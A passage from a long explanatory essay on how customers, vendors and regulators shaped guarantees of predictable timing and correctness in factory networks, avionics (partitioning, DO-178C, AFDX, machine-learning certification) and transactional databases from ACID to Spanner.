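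The change from 5 to 10 megabits hurt Concord, and version 3.0 of the specification hurt INI. Version 3.0 appeared in 1987 and was incompatible with version 2.1. Ungermann complained that the new standard had made INI's products obsolete just as the company was putting most of its resources into them. That October, General Electric gave up its stake in INI in exchange for shares in Ungermann-Bass. Two years before version 3.0 came out, INI had already missed its sales target by more than half, so Ungermann had an interest in blaming the standard. But customers also had good reason to wait, and in 1988 Tech Monitor reported that General Motors was installing version 2.1 at three more plants while the rest of the industry waited for 3.0.

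MAP was also a poor fit for the most demanding work. *Design and Evaluation of Real-Time Communication for FieldBus-Based Manufacturing Systems* (Shin and Chou, 1996), which General Motors partly funded, concludes that MAP could not guarantee delivery before a deadline. Each message passed through seven layers of software in the sending machine and seven in the receiving one, so it met at least 14 sources of delay. Token bus limited only the wait to use the cable. A version called Mini-MAP removed most of the layers, but nobody had deployed it by the end of 1988.

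General Motors asked for a network that would connect everything and have predictable timing, but the protocol layers that let everything connect made the timing less predictable.

IBM's token ring, an office network, had none of MAP's incompatible versions and was backed by the largest computer company in the world. Yet most suppliers, businesses and government agencies eventually moved to Ethernet, as eWeek recounts. Changing specifications and heavy software probably made MAP fail sooner and more completely, but token ring avoided both problems and still lost, which suggests that Ethernet's volume was the main cause.

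### Bounded delay survives inside the machine

Factories continued to buy bounded delay in small, simple networks called fieldbuses, which connect the sensors, motors and controllers of a machine or a small group of machines. European projects started several in the early 1980s. A group of users and laboratories wrote the requirements for the French one, FIP. The German one, PROFIBUS, passed a token among its controllers, which then communicated with the simpler devices. Customers also wanted a fieldbus because it replaced the separate pair of wires running to every sensor.

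Shin and Chou show how such a network could guarantee delivery. Their design uses the three layers of a draft American fieldbus standard and puts a scheduler in charge of each cable. A device that needs a guarantee tells the scheduler how many messages it may send and how soon they must arrive. A device that may send two half-millisecond messages every 20 milliseconds needs 5 percent of the cable's time. Ignoring overhead, the scheduler can accept 20 such devices and must refuse the twenty-first. On early Ethernet, the extra device would have joined anyway and increased the delays for every device.

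### How Ethernet acquired guarantees

Manufacturing Automation observes that industrial networks tend to follow the larger commercial market. In the 1990s, office customers wanted faster networks, and network equipment makers responded with switches. Each device had its own cable to a switch, which passed messages only to the port where they were needed. The cables were full-duplex, so they carried traffic in both directions at once. Two stations no longer shared a wire, so collisions disappeared, and factories got a more predictable network as a by-product of the office demand for speed.

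Messages can still queue inside a switch. If 30 devices each send a full-size message to the same controller over a 100-megabit link, every message occupies the link for 0.123 milliseconds, and the last one waits about 3.6 milliseconds for the 29 ahead of it. This is the maximum wait only if each device sends one message at a time and the switch has enough memory to hold them all. A camera that suddenly sends thousands of messages would make the wait longer, so engineers have to limit what each device may send, as aircraft makers do on Ethernet networks in airliners.

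EtherCAT, which the German company Beckhoff introduced in 2003, avoids the queue altogether. It usually connects the devices in a chain, and each cycle works as follows:

1. The controller sends a single message with a reserved space for every device.
2. The first device reads its instructions and inserts its own data while the message is still passing through.
3. Every other device along the chain does the same.
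4. The last device sends the message back to the controller.

Suppose 30 devices each have 8 bytes of data. With overhead, the message is about 300 bytes long and takes 24 microseconds to send at 100 megabits a second. If each device delays it by 1 microsecond, the controller has fresh data from all 30 after about 54 microseconds. Only the controller can start a message, so messages never collide or queue. But every device needs a special chip, and ordinary office traffic can't use the chain directly.

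Time-sensitive networking (TSN), a newer set of IEEE standards, lets control messages and ordinary traffic share the same switches. The devices and switches synchronise their clocks, and engineers reserve a period in each cycle for control messages, perhaps 200 microseconds out of every 1,000. Shortly before that period begins, the switches hold back any ordinary message that would not finish in time, so every link on the control messages' route is free when they need it. The guarantee depends on the clocks staying synchronised and on somebody working out the schedule for the whole network.

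### What factories buy now

Industrial Ethernet makes up 79 percent of newly installed factory nodes (connected devices or machines), up from 34 percent in 2015, according to *Industrial network market shares report 2026* (Jansson, 2026). The older fieldbuses make up 14 percent and wireless networks 7 percent. HMS Networks, a Swedish maker of industrial networking equipment, based these estimates on its own data and information from others in the industry.

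"Industrial Ethernet" covers several incompatible products, and they differ in the timing they offer:

| Variant | Share of new nodes | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| PROFINET | 30% | The basic version gives control messages priority; an optional version reserves time for them |
| EtherNet/IP | 25% | Ordinary switched Ethernet; the delay depends on how engineers set up the network |
| EtherCAT | 20% | Guaranteed by the design |
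| Modbus TCP | 5% | No guarantee |
| CC-Link IE | 3% | Guaranteed, by passing a token or, in the TSN version, by a schedule |
| POWERLINK | 1% | Guaranteed; a controller gives each device its turn |

With 2 percent for smaller variants, these shares add up to 86 percent instead of 79. They may be shares of wired nodes only, which would explain most of the gap, but they are a rough guide at best.

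EtherCAT, CC-Link IE and POWERLINK, which are designed to guarantee a maximum delay, have a combined share of about 24 percent, compared with 30 percent for EtherNet/IP and Modbus TCP, which don't guarantee one on their own. PROFINET's 30 percent could count toward either group, since the figures don't show how many customers use the version that reserves time. EtherCAT's share rose by three points in a year, so there is clearly demand for guarantees, especially among builders of machines whose motors have to move in sync. But EtherNet/IP is the leading variant in North America, and Jansson reports that it is particularly strong in the car industry, where General Motors once insisted on token bus.

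## Aircraft electronics: isolated programs and guaranteed delays

Airliners use Ethernet too, but before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show that critical messages arrive on time. Airlines buy the aircraft and decades of spare parts. Aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus buy most of the electronics, or avionics, from suppliers such as Honeywell, Thales and Collins Aerospace. A new design cannot enter service without a certificate from an aviation authority, chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

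In 1929 the airlines founded Aeronautical Radio, Inc., or ARINC, to run their radio stations. A committee of airline engineers within ARINC later began to write avionics standards. A typical ARINC standard fixes the size, connectors and signals of a piece of equipment, so that an airline can replace one maker's radio with another's. The airlines mainly wanted suppliers to compete. Aircraft makers and suppliers also take part in the committee work, so the idea for an ARINC standard didn't necessarily come from the airlines.

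### From separate boxes to shared computers

The Boeing 757 and 767 of the early 1980s had a separate computer for each major function, such as managing the flight plan or handling communications. *Deterministic Ethernet for Avionics* (Oishi, 2008) calls this a federated architecture. It keeps faults from spreading with almost no extra work. If the maintenance recorder freezes, the flight displays keep working because the two share little more than some wiring. But each computer needs its own housing, power supply and cooling, and the airline has to keep spares for it.

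The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, put several of these functions into a shared cabinet, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. Boeing and its customers wanted less weight and fewer parts, and no authority had asked for shared computers. Sharing made certification harder because a fault in one program could overwrite another's data or use up its processor time. Boeing and its supplier had to show that this could not happen.

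ARINC 653, a standard from 1997, sets out how to keep the programs apart. Each one runs in a partition, with memory and processor time that engineers fix before the flight. The processor's memory hardware blocks any attempt to write outside the partition's own area. To divide the time, the operating system follows a schedule called the major frame, which repeats for as long as the computer is on. A 40-millisecond frame for three programs might look like this:

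| Time in the frame | Program |
|---|---|
| 0–5 ms | Flight displays |
| 5–17 ms | Flight management |
| 17–20 ms | Unused |
| 20–25 ms | Flight displays |
| 25–31 ms | Maintenance log |
| 31–40 ms | Unused |

If a bug sends flight management into an endless loop, the operating system suspends it at 17 milliseconds and the displays start at 20 as usual. The same rule wastes time when nothing is wrong. If flight management finishes in 4 milliseconds, no other program can use the remaining 8, and another 12 of the 40 milliseconds are not assigned to any program. An office operating system would give spare time to whichever program could use it.

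Fixed slots also lengthen the worst-case delay. If a pilot's instruction arrives just after the flight management program has read its inputs at 5 milliseconds, the program won't read it until 45 milliseconds and may not finish processing it until 57. A job that needs at most 12 milliseconds of computing can therefore take 52. An engineer can calculate this delay on paper, as with a factory controller's scan.

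Programs exchange messages only through ports that the operating system controls. *Response time analysis in AFDX networks*, by Gutiérrez, Palencia and González Harbour, describes the two kinds of port. In a sampling port, each new message overwrites the last, which suits a reading such as altitude. A queueing port keeps messages in order until the program reads them.

The 777's cabinet, a partitioned computer built by an aircraft maker and a supplier, was flying before the committee published ARINC 653. The standard added a common interface, which lets a supplier move a program to another vendor's operating system. This extended the airlines' old interest in interchangeable parts to software. The partitioning itself owed more to the authorities, but aircraft makers also had a reason to want it, because partitions make it much easier to tell whose program failed when programs from three suppliers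 share a computer.

### DO-178C and code that engineers can trace

Engineers must expect a failure that could destroy a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate this by flying. For software, the authorities instead look at how the supplier wrote and checked it.

DO-178C, which dates from 2011, lists the evidence they expect. An international committee wrote it, and both the FAA and EASA accept it as the standard way to comply, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins. The worse the possible effect of a failure, the more objectives the supplier has to meet:

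| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
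| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | None |

Imagine a program that raises the panels on the wing that slow the aircraft after landing. It raises them if the aircraft is on the ground and either the brakes or reverse thrust is on. One test in which the panels go up exercises the statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which they stay down. For level A, the tests have to show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four:

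| Test | On the ground | Brakes | Reverse thrust | Panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | On | Off | Up |
| 2 | No | On | Off | Down |
| 3 | Yes | Off | Off | Down |
| 4 | Yes | Off | On | Up |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the brakes, and tests 3 and 4 only in reverse thrust. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

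Even level A doesn't require a test of every path through the program, since 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row already create about a million paths. Short code with few decisions comes closest to having every path tested. The supplier also has to link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. At levels A to C, the supplier must also trace the code back to the requirements, and remove or justify any feature that no requirement mentions. Designers therefore have good reason to choose a table of stored values over an elaborate algorithm when either would work.

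Partitions also reduce the work of meeting DO-178C. On a shared computer without partitions, every program has to meet the level of the most critical one. If the computer is partitioned, the maintenance log in the schedule above could meet the 26 objectives of level D while the displays meet the 71 of level A, and the supplier could change the log without testing the displays again.

Airlines may not have insisted on level A evidence themselves. Seat-back entertainment offers a rough comparison, because the same airlines buy it for the same aircraft, but its failure usually has no effect on safety. Many of these systems run on Linux or Android, and passengers sometimes see them restart. The comparison is unfair to the airlines, who lose far less when a film stops than when a cockpit display goes blank. But it suggests that the demand for level A evidence comes mostly from the authorities,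 and that aircraft makers pass it on to their suppliers.

### Three networks

As the number of digital functions grew, aircraft makers changed how they connected these functions. The main designs were ARINC 429, ARINC 629 and AFDX (Avionics Full Duplex Switched Ethernet).

| | ARINC 429 | ARINC 629 | AFDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 100 kilobits a second | 2 megabits a second | Usually 100 megabits a second |
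| Who may send | One box on each pair of wires | All boxes, in turn | Each box on its own cable to a switch |
| What limits the delay | No other sender on the wires | Fixed waiting times | A limit on every flow of messages |
| Airliners | Boeing 757 and 767, Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 | Airbus A380 and A350, Boeing 787 |

ARINC 429 is the easiest to analyse. One box sends 32-bit words at regular intervals, and each receiver on the wires picks out the ones it needs. No other sender can interfere. But a reply needs a second pair of wires, and if ten boxes must all send data to one another, each sender's wires must reach nine receivers, which makes 90 connections. Oishi says that the standard defined about a hundred kinds of data word in 1978, and that by 2004 the definitions filled nearly 200 pages.

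Boeing developed ARINC 629 so that many boxes could share one cable. After sending, a box waits for a fixed interval and then until the cable has been silent for a short gap. The gap has a different length for each box, so two boxes don't normally start sending together. If all the messages fit into the interval, each box gets one turn per interval. The design needed special chips, and special couplers to attach boxes to the cable, and almost nothing except the 777 used them. Boeing has delivered fewer than 2,000 of those aircraft in three decades, a tiny number by the standards of the electronics industry.

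Boeing had more success with its own network, ARINC 629, than General Motors had with token bus, because 777 suppliers had to use it and the aircraft could work without anyone else adopting it. Low volume was still a disadvantage, and Boeing eventually chose AFDX for the 787.

Grams, in *Ethernet for Aerospace Applications*, credits the original AFDX design to Airbus. According to a handbook chapter by Scharbarg and Fraboul (2017), as summarised by Taylor & Francis, Airbus chose this design because it could reuse existing components and development tools and get better performance. The chapter also explains that messages can queue in an aircraft's switches, as they do in a factory's, so the designer has to prove that no switch will run out of memory and lose a message, and find an upper limit for every delay.

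Airbus therefore took Ethernet's cables and message format and added rules. It could not use office switches because, as Grams points out, standard switches don't work with AFDX. Every message also travels over two separate networks, and the receiver keeps the first good copy. Oishi puts the weight saving on the A380 at about 100 kilograms, mostly from ARINC 429 wiring. The aircraft weighs some 277 tonnes empty, so the extra capacity and simpler wiring probably mattered more. The authorities wanted evidence that messages arrive in time but did not prescribe any of the three networks, and Airbus looked for the cheapest fast network for which it could provide that evidence.

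### Virtual links

AFDX limits delay by giving every flow of messages a *virtual link*, a one-way route from one sender to one or more receivers. Engineers set two numbers for each link. One is the largest frame it may carry (a frame is a single Ethernet message). The other is the shortest time between frames, which can be 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 milliseconds. For frames of 1,518 bytes at most every 2 milliseconds, the link can use

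1,518 × 8 ÷ 0.002 = 6,072,000 bits a second,

or about 6.1 megabits. With the 20 bytes of markers and spacing that Ethernet adds around each frame, it takes up 6.15 megabits of the cable's 100.

By that measure 16 such links would fit on one cable, but the standard has a stricter rule. Links that share a sender may have frames ready at the same moment, so a frame sometimes has to wait for the others. Gutiérrez and colleagues give the limit on this variation, which engineers call jitter:

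40 µs + (time to send one full frame from every link) ≤ 500 µs

A full-size frame takes 123 microseconds (µs) to send. Three links bring the total to 409 µs and a fourth would bring it to 532 µs, so the sender may have only three. Those three use about 18 percent of the cable's capacity. A sender can have more links if their frames are smaller, but much of the capacity must still go unused to maintain the guarantee.

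The sender spaces out its frames, and the switch checks the spacing. If a faulty computer sends without pause, the switch discards the excess frames, so the guarantees on the other links still hold.

### Working out the longest delay

An engineer calculates a message's worst-case delay by adding up the longest time it can spend at each stage. In this example, the message fits into one frame on the 2-millisecond link and passes through one switch, where ten other links may each have a full-size frame waiting for the same receiver. The hardware figures are the maximums in the standard.

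| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Waiting until the link may send again | 2.000 ms |
| Waiting for the sender's other links | 0.500 ms |
| Sending hardware | 0.150 ms |
| Cable to the switch | 0.123 ms |
| Switch hardware | 0.100 ms |
| Queue behind ten other frames | 1.230 ms |
| Cable to the receiver | 0.123 ms |
| Receiving hardware | 0.150 ms |
| **Total** | **4.376 ms** |

On an otherwise idle network the message would arrive within 0.65 milliseconds. The queue has a definite maximum because the ten links must also space out their frames. If they too have 2-millisecond intervals, none can add a second frame before the queue clears.

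With several switches, each queue alters the spacing of the frames that reach the next one, which makes the worst-case delay much harder to calculate. In *Response time analysis in AFDX networks with sub-virtual links and prioritized switches*, Gutiérrez, Palencia and González Harbour review the available methods. One method finds the exact worst case, but only for networks with up to 50 virtual links, and an airliner can have hundreds. For larger networks, engineers use methods that give a safe upper limit, somewhat above the true worst case. Another method calculates the probability of each delay but can't guarantee a maximum.

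The programs at either end add their own delays. With the schedule above, flight management could take 52 milliseconds to deal with a message that had spent less than 5 on the network. A faster network would hardly help in that case, so engineers have to analyse the computers and the network together.

### Why multicore processors took so long

By the mid-2000s, chip makers were putting several processor cores on each chip because their main customers wanted faster servers and personal computers. Avionics suppliers buy too few chips to change such a decision. The single-core chips they knew how to certify became harder to find, and the new multicore chips made their programs' timing less regular.

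Cores usually share a path to memory. Suppose a display program needs 2.5 milliseconds of computing and 20,000 reads from memory. If each read takes 0.1 microseconds, the program finishes in 4.5 milliseconds and fits its 5-millisecond slot. On a four-core chip whose memory serves the cores in turn, each read may have to wait for three others and take 0.4 microseconds. If every read takes that long, the program needs 10.5 milliseconds and can't finish in its slot, even though ARINC 653 still starts the slot on time.

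Engineers call each shared part that can cause such a delay an interference channel. Caches and the connections between cores are also interference channels, and chip makers often keep their details secret. A supplier who can't find out how the connections work can measure many runs without knowing whether they included the worst case. The simplest early solution was to switch off all but one core, which made the chip acceptable but lost most of the benefit of having several cores.

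The authorities set out what they expected in a joint position paper, CAST-32A, in 2016. EASA turned it into formal guidance, AMC 20-193, in 2022, and the FAA published its equivalent, AC 20-193, in 2024. For software at levels A to C on a chip with two or more active cores, a supplier generally has to:

- fix the chip's settings and protect them against accidental changes;
- find the interference channels and show how the design limits their effects;
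- show that the programs together never need more memory or communication capacity than the chip has;
- test each program's timing with the other programs running, unless the partitions are strong enough to justify testing it separately;
- plan how the system will detect and contain a failure of the chip.

These rules let the supplier choose the chip. In practice, they favour chips whose makers will explain how the cores share memory, and operating systems that can limit each core's use of that memory.

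### Machine learning in certified aircraft

A neural network conflicts with DO-178C in a different way. Its designers train it on examples instead of writing its behaviour down as requirements. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers called weights, and engineers can't trace any individual weight to a requirement. Coverage tests also stop being useful. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of the neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100 percent coverage.

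Bezzecchi and colleagues say the outputs of a neural network whose weights no longer change are neither random nor unpredictable. Many networks also perform the same arithmetic for every input, so their timing can be steadier than an ordinary program's. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European standards committee for aviation AI, describes AI software as "fundamentally non-deterministic", which is misleading for networks with fixed weights. The supplier still lacks assurance about how such a network will behave, particularly on inputs that differ from the training examples.

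EASA's answer is *learning assurance*, which moves much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. The supplier must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent them, and test the finished model on separate data. Under EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the agency will at first accept no machine learning in items at level A or B. It will accept models that learn from unlabelled examples only at level D.

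The FAA has started with individual projects. Collins proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a compute-heavy algorithm. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA agreed on a method for showing that the network complies with existing rules, and did not treat the network more leniently for being a small part of a larger system.

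Aircraft makers want both authorities to accept the same evidence, as the authorities already do with DO-178C. EUROCAE and its American partner, SAE International, are therefore writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reports about 1,800 comments on a first ballot and a target date of June 2026. In early December 2026 the standard was still a draft, and EUROCAE gave 31 December as the new target. The first edition will cover software up to level C. The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates on how suppliers develop a model. The agency would rather see measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

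Neither EASA nor the FAA is ready to let a model keep learning in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, EASA says that learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". A supplier can retrain the model on the ground and install the new version through a documented change. The FAA likewise plans to begin with models that stay fixed after installation, and the joint standard excludes models that keep learning. An aircraft certificate covers a particular design, and a model that changed its weights in flight would no longer be the one the authority had examined.

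The European rules are also unfinished. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, according to its page for the proposal. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had not yet answered public comments and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a new draft of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with no person present.

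AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported in October 2025 that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first systems certified in Europe to warn pilots that they might run off the end of a runway, followed by systems that spot other aircraft.

The requirements are already affecting designs. EASA notes in the 2024 paper that some applicants are returning to AI that works from explicit rules and stored knowledge because of aviation's safety standards. Pilots' unions are adding to this pressure. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. Manufacturers, however, want machine learning for jobs that ordinary software does badly, such as recognising obstacles in poor visibility.

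AI is easier to introduce on the ground, where people can check its work before anything flies. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. On that principle, a language model could draft flight software if engineers then put the code through all the reviews and tests DO-178C requires.

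## Business databases: transactions, audit trails and the NoSQL alternative

Banks have largely had to decide for themselves how much assurance to pay for in the databases that hold their balances, because no authority certifies those databases the way aviation authorities examine flight software before an airliner can carry passengers. Banks mainly wanted the balances to be right even if the computer crashed halfway through a payment or two people used one account at the same moment. They cared less about worst-case timing than aircraft makers did.

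Database makers met buyers' demand for predictability with the transaction, a group of steps that the database treats as one. In the 2000s, some large web companies gave up some of the guarantees of transactions to keep their sites running. Within about a decade, several NoSQL databases had added transactions.

### What a transaction guarantees

Jim Gray, who worked on databases at IBM and then at the computer maker Tandem, took the idea from contract law. In *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), he compares a transaction to a wedding, where the minister asks both partners for their agreement and either both end up married or neither does. Two years later Haerder and Reuter, in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, listed four properties and gave them the name ACID. For a transfer of $50 between two accounts, they mean:

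- **Atomicity:** the database makes both changes or neither, so it never keeps the withdrawal without the deposit.
- **Consistency:** the transfer leaves the data obeying the bank's rules, such as a ban on negative balances.
- **Isolation:** other transactions can't see the transfer half done. A program adding up all the accounts won't find $50 missing.
- **Durability:** once the database reports that the transfer is complete, a crash can't erase it.

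These properties make results predictable, but they don't guarantee speed or prevent mistaken transfers. If a clerk sends the $50 to the wrong customer, the database will store that transfer just as reliably, and the bank will have to correct it with a second transaction.

### How a log repairs a crash

A crash can leave one balance updated on disk and the other unchanged. To repair this, the database keeps a log of every change. Suppose Ann has $200, Ben has $100, and Ann sends Ben $50:

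```
transfer 17   Ann   old 200   new 150
transfer 17   Ben   old 100   new 150
transfer 17   COMMIT
```

The database saves each change in the log before it alters the stored balance, so engineers call this write-ahead logging. If the computer crashes before the third line is safely on disk, the recovery program restores the old values, $200 and $100. If the crash comes later, the program sets both balances to $150, whether or not either change had reached the disk. A second crash during the repair does no harm, because the program can set a balance to $150 twice with the same result.

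Some actions can't be reversed. Gray's example is a cash dispenser, which has to wait for the commit record before it pays out.

Customers needed this protection often. Haerder and Reuter assumed that a system would crash several times a week and should recover within a few minutes. They expected a disk to fail once or twice a year, which meant restoring a copy of the database and repeating every transaction since the copy was made.

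The log resembles an accountant's books. Gray points out that accountants never alter the books, and correct an error by adding a new entry. Early computers also left old records unaltered because they wrote a new tape each day, but disks made it faster to overwrite the old value. A recovery log preserves that value, though usually only for as long as the database might need it for recovery. Haerder and Reuter's sample program for a transfer therefore has a separate step, labelled "keep audit trail", that adds a line to a history table. Because this step is part of the same transaction, the program can't move the money without also recording the transfer.

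### Two withdrawals from one account

Isolation is the hardest property to provide. Suppose an account holds $100, a bank keeps one copy of its database in New York and another in London, and two people with cards for the account each ask for $80 at the same moment:

| | New York | London |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a balance of $100 | Reads a balance of $100 |
| 2 | Approves $80 | Approves $80 |
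| 3 | Records a balance of $20 | Records a balance of $20 |

The bank has paid out $160 and the account should be $60 overdrawn. Comparing the balances won't reveal the problem, because both copies show $20.

*Serializable* transactions prevent this because they must give the same result as running the transactions one after another in some order. Whichever withdrawal goes first leaves $20, so the bank has to refuse the other one. A common method is to send every change to an account through one leading copy, which locks the record until the first withdrawal is finished. But if New York has the leading copy and the connection between the cities fails, London must either turn its customer away or approve the withdrawal and risk the $60.

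The same mistake can happen on a single computer. Under a weak form of isolation called read committed, a transaction sees only finished changes. The $100 is finished, so two programs can both read it before either writes $20. A stronger form, repeatable read, traditionally locks each record a program has read until that program finishes. Each program then waits for the other to release its lock. The database detects this and cancels one of them, and when that program retries, it reads $20.

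### What banks and airlines bought

In 1973 Bank of America wanted to put its tellers online, and its request to suppliers became the model for a standard test. DeWitt and Levine give the main requirements in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*. The system had to serve 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts. It had to process 100 transactions a second, answer 95 percent of them within a second, and be available 99.5 percent of the time, which allowed about 44 hours of downtime a year. According to Gray and Levine (2005), in *Thousands of DebitCredit Transactions-Per-Second*, the hardware would have cost more than $10 million, and no commercial database could run 100 transactions a second until 1976.

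These figures cover speed and availability. The bank surely wanted correct balances too, but it could not have used the term "ACID", which was coined ten years later.

Airlines had been running large online systems for longer, and they accepted fewer guarantees. *One Thousand Transactions Per Second* (Gray, Good and colleagues, 1984) describes the airlines' main software, TPF, which handled about 800 transactions a second, compared with 200 for good general-purpose systems. TPF did not protect the integrity of the data, so each airline's programmers had to do that themselves. Airlines probably accepted this because their errors were easier to correct than a bank's. An airline that sells a seat twice can put one passenger on a later flight, whereas a bank that loses a deposit has to find out whose money it was.

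Systems that offered speed without guarantees were also cheaper. Gray and colleagues put the five-year price for each transaction per second at about $40,000 on TPF and $60,000 or more on a general-purpose system. For 1,000 transactions a second, the general-purpose system cost an extra $20 million, or $4 million a year. To recover that, a buyer would have to employ about 40 fewer programmers and support staff. The group complained that customers still chose systems by price per transaction and ignored the cost of programming.

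Bank of America planned to use TPF for a new high-volume system, and its developers were adding transaction logging and recovery from disk failures. This is strong evidence of demand, since the bank was paying staff to build a guarantee that the cheaper product lacked. One of the paper's authors worked at the bank, but three others worked for Tandem, which sold systems with logging built in.

### Vendors write the test

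Gray turned the bank's request into a benchmark called DebitCredit, which he published in the magazine Datamation in April 1985. Each transaction changed a customer's balance, added an audit record to a history file and updated the records for the teller and the branch. Of the 24 people he credited, 14 worked for vendors and two were users.

Vendors quickly began to abuse the test by leaving out requirements to get better scores, according to *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998). In 1988 the analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to police the results. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, appeared in November 1989 and included tests for the ACID properties. Gray, Tandem's representative, wrote that part. The council loosened the timing requirement, from 95 percent of transactions within one second to 90 percent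 within two.

Vendors could no longer switch off the log for speed and still publish an official score. The durability tests also improved the products. DeWitt and Levine say the tests exposed "countless recovery bugs", even in mature databases that customers already relied on.

One vendor repeatedly asked the council to accept read committed isolation in a later benchmark, TPC-C. Gray flew to San Diego to argue that this would allow wrong answers, and won. DeWitt and Levine date the meeting to 1993, though Gray compared the proposal to a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip that did not make headlines until late 1994.

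In another dispute, a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding a special kind of transaction to its database purely to raise its TPC-A score. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written. The council then banned features that helped only with benchmarks and required an approved auditor to check every result before publication. Oracle withdrew its scores in 1994.

Vendors and their researchers developed and defined transactions and wrote the tests, with little direct involvement from customers. In June 1994, TPC (1994) listed 47 members, nearly all of them computer or software companies. The list included the Australian government but no banks or airlines.

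Customers still influenced the result. A bank had supplied the workload, and vendors spent heavily on audited tests because buyers compared the scores. But buyers who looked mainly at price per transaction would have rewarded a vendor for weakening the guarantees. The ACID rules prevented this by requiring every vendor to meet the same minimum before competing on price. Without the council, transactions would probably have survived, since Bank of America was building them for itself, but general-purpose databases might have offered weaker versions.

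### Why Amazon gave up some guarantees

By the mid-2000s Amazon ran its shop on tens of thousands of servers, and some were always failing. It wanted customers to be able to add items to a shopping cart even if a whole data centre went down. A database that requires its copies to agree has to reject some changes when the copies can't communicate.

Amazon's engineers therefore built Dynamo, which accepts the change and resolves any conflict later. The company's chief technology officer reproduced their paper in a blog post, *Amazon's Dynamo* (All Things Distributed, 2007). Dynamo finds each item by a single key, changes one item at a time and gives no isolation guarantee. It became a model for NoSQL, a loose name for databases that drop the tables and query language of ordinary business databases, and often their transactions.

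Suppose a customer adds a book to a cart through one copy of the database and a kettle through another while the two are disconnected. Dynamo keeps both versions of the cart. When the shopping program next reads the cart, it can merge them into one cart with both items. If the customer had deleted a lamp in one version, a simple merge might bring it back, but the customer can delete it again before paying.

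Bank balances can't be merged this way. If two copies of a $100 account each record a different $80 withdrawal, both show a balance of $20, and the bank can't tell from those balances that $160 has been withdrawn. If the bank stored a list of withdrawals instead, the merged list would show both, but by then the customers would have left with the cash. Many banks accept that risk for small withdrawals when a cash machine loses its connection.

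Cost was another reason. Most of Amazon's services only looked items up by key, so the engineers considered it wasteful to buy the expensive hardware and hire the skilled staff that a full relational database needed.

Amazon still wanted predictability, but in response times. An ordinary page could require answers from more than 150 services, so even rare slow answers would delay many pages, as in Dean and Barroso's example. Amazon's teams therefore made agreements with one another about the 99.9th percentile of response times. In the paper's example, a team promises that its service will answer 99.9 percent of requests within 300 milliseconds, provided it receives no more than 500 a second. The engineers did not aim higher than 99.9 percent because it would have cost too much.

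### Why Google's engineers wanted transactions back

Google had made a similar choice with Bigtable, a very large database that could change one row atomically but had no transactions across several rows. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) reports that Google's engineers often complained about this. Many moved to Megastore, another internal system, which kept data consistent across data centres and had a data model that was easier to manage. Megastore was slow, but at least 300 applications used it, including Gmail and Calendar. These engineers were choosing tools inside one company, not buying in a market, but they gave up speed for consistency and easier management.

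Google then built Spanner, which runs transactions across data centres. Corbett and colleagues thought it was better for programmers to have transactions and deal with slow ones as they appeared than to keep writing code to make up for the lack of them.

Spanner's first customer was F1, a database for Google's advertising business, AdWords. In *F1*, Shute, Vingralek and colleagues accepted slower commits in return for consistent data. The engineers had plenty of experience with systems like Dynamo, in which copies of the data agree only eventually. According to *F1* (2015), a blog review of the system, they judged a database without ACID guarantees "simply not feasible" for AdWords because every part of the business logic would have had to allow for inconsistent data. sfu-innovation's course notes, *F1*, quote their conclusion that handling inconsistent data was "ultimately not worth the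 performance gains".

The commercial NoSQL databases followed. MongoDB, which had offered atomic changes only within a single document, added transactions across several documents in 2018 and extended them to databases spread over many servers in 2019. Amazon added transactions to DynamoDB, a public service that grew out of its work on Dynamo, in late 2018. A DynamoDB transaction can now cover up to 100 items, and Amazon charges about twice as much for a transactional write as for an ordinary one. Both companies had sold their databases for years without transactions, so the change suggests that they were losing customers, or expected to, as DEC's late conversion to ladder diagrams did. Transactions are optional in both databases, so a customer can use them for orders and skip them for a page counter.

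### Ordering transactions with uncertain clocks

Spanner gives every transaction a timestamp. If one transaction finishes before another starts, the first must get the earlier timestamp, even if the two run on different continents. Ordinary clocks can't ensure this because they differ by a few milliseconds.

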